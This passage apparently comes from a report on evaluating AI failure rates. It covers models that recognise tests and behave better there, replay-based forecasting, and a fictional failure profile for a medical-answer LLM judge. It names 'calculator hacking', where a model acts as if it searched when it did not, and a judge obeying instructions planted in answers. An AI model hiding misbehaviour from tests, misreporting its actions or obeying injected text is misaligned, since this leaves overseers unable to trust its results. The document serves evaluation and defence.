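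A model may not change its behaviour when it recognises a test, but if it does, the test results could greatly understate its failure rate. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only 100 of 10,000 failure-free trials are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate there rises from 0.03% to 3%. Fitting a line to the highest scores wouldn't help, because almost all the scores would come from tests the model recognised.

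Williams and colleagues address this problem with the replayed conversations in the table. They take real conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. This makes the test hard to recognise and its queries representative of recent use. Before looking at the production data, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts usually got the direction right. Over all 20 kinds, however, they were no more accurate than assuming no change.

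The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues also note that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

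### A failure profile for a fictional judge

An evaluator can collect the findings of all these tests in a failure profile, which describes each known way a scorer fails and how its users will respond. Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers 2 million questions about medicines each month. The assistant writes several answers to each question, and an LLM judge picks the best one and blocks it if the dose looks unsafe.

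| | Overrates long answers | Obeys text in the answer | Misses a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Choosing among many answers, some of them padded | An answer contains instructions to the judge | An otherwise good answer gives a wrong dose |
| Onset | Accuracy peaks somewhere between 30 and 200 answers | The first deliberate attempt | At any time; up to 6 misses a month |
| Severity | Accuracy falls from 84% to 78% at 500 answers | Any answer can get full marks | A patient could come to harm |
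| Detectability | Only human labels reveal it, because the judge's scores keep rising | A filter catches direct commands but not reworded ones | The scores give no sign, but a pharmacist would notice |
| Confidence | High for this assistant, low for the next version | High that the attack works; nobody knows how often people will try it | Moderate, because planted errors may differ from real ones |
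| Action | Choose among at most 30 answers and repeat the sweep for each new version | Delay release until the harness separates answers from instructions | Add a rule-based dose check and have pharmacists review every disagreement |

The onset takes a different form in each column. For long answers, it is the failure budget, measured as the number of answers to choose from. For instructions to the judge, it depends on when somebody tries the attack. For wrong doses, it is a monthly count derived from the 3/n bound.

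Suppose a company plants wrong doses in 1,000 of its AI assistant's answers, and the judge that checks the answers catches all of them. The judge's miss rate is then at most about 0.3%. If the assistant gives two million answers a month and earlier checks show that one in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, it produces about 2,000 wrong doses a month, and the judge would miss at most about six. Establishing the same limit from ordinary answers would take about a million trials in which no wrong dose got past the judge. The company should plant the errors in answers that the judge has already picked as the best of 30, because that selection may favour answers whose flaws the judge overlooks.

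Current safety reports contain parts of such a profile. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These results show how a model handles difficult cases but not how often such cases occur. Williams and colleagues had to fit a separate formula to turn the results into expected rates. Replayed conversations gave better estimates for six of nine kinds of prohibited content. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks, which remain necessary for rare failures.

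Ulurmak and Kurban argue that the EU AI Act and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, create a need for safety evidence that people can interpret and combine. They found that developers don't consistently apply any single protocol, and that companies use different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and tying each result to a particular model version, which would make the onset and confidence entries comparable between companies. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

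Williams and colleagues also propose that developers publish their forecasts in system cards and check them after release. Before launch, the fictional company could publish its limit of six missed doses per month, then later compare it with the number its pharmacists find.
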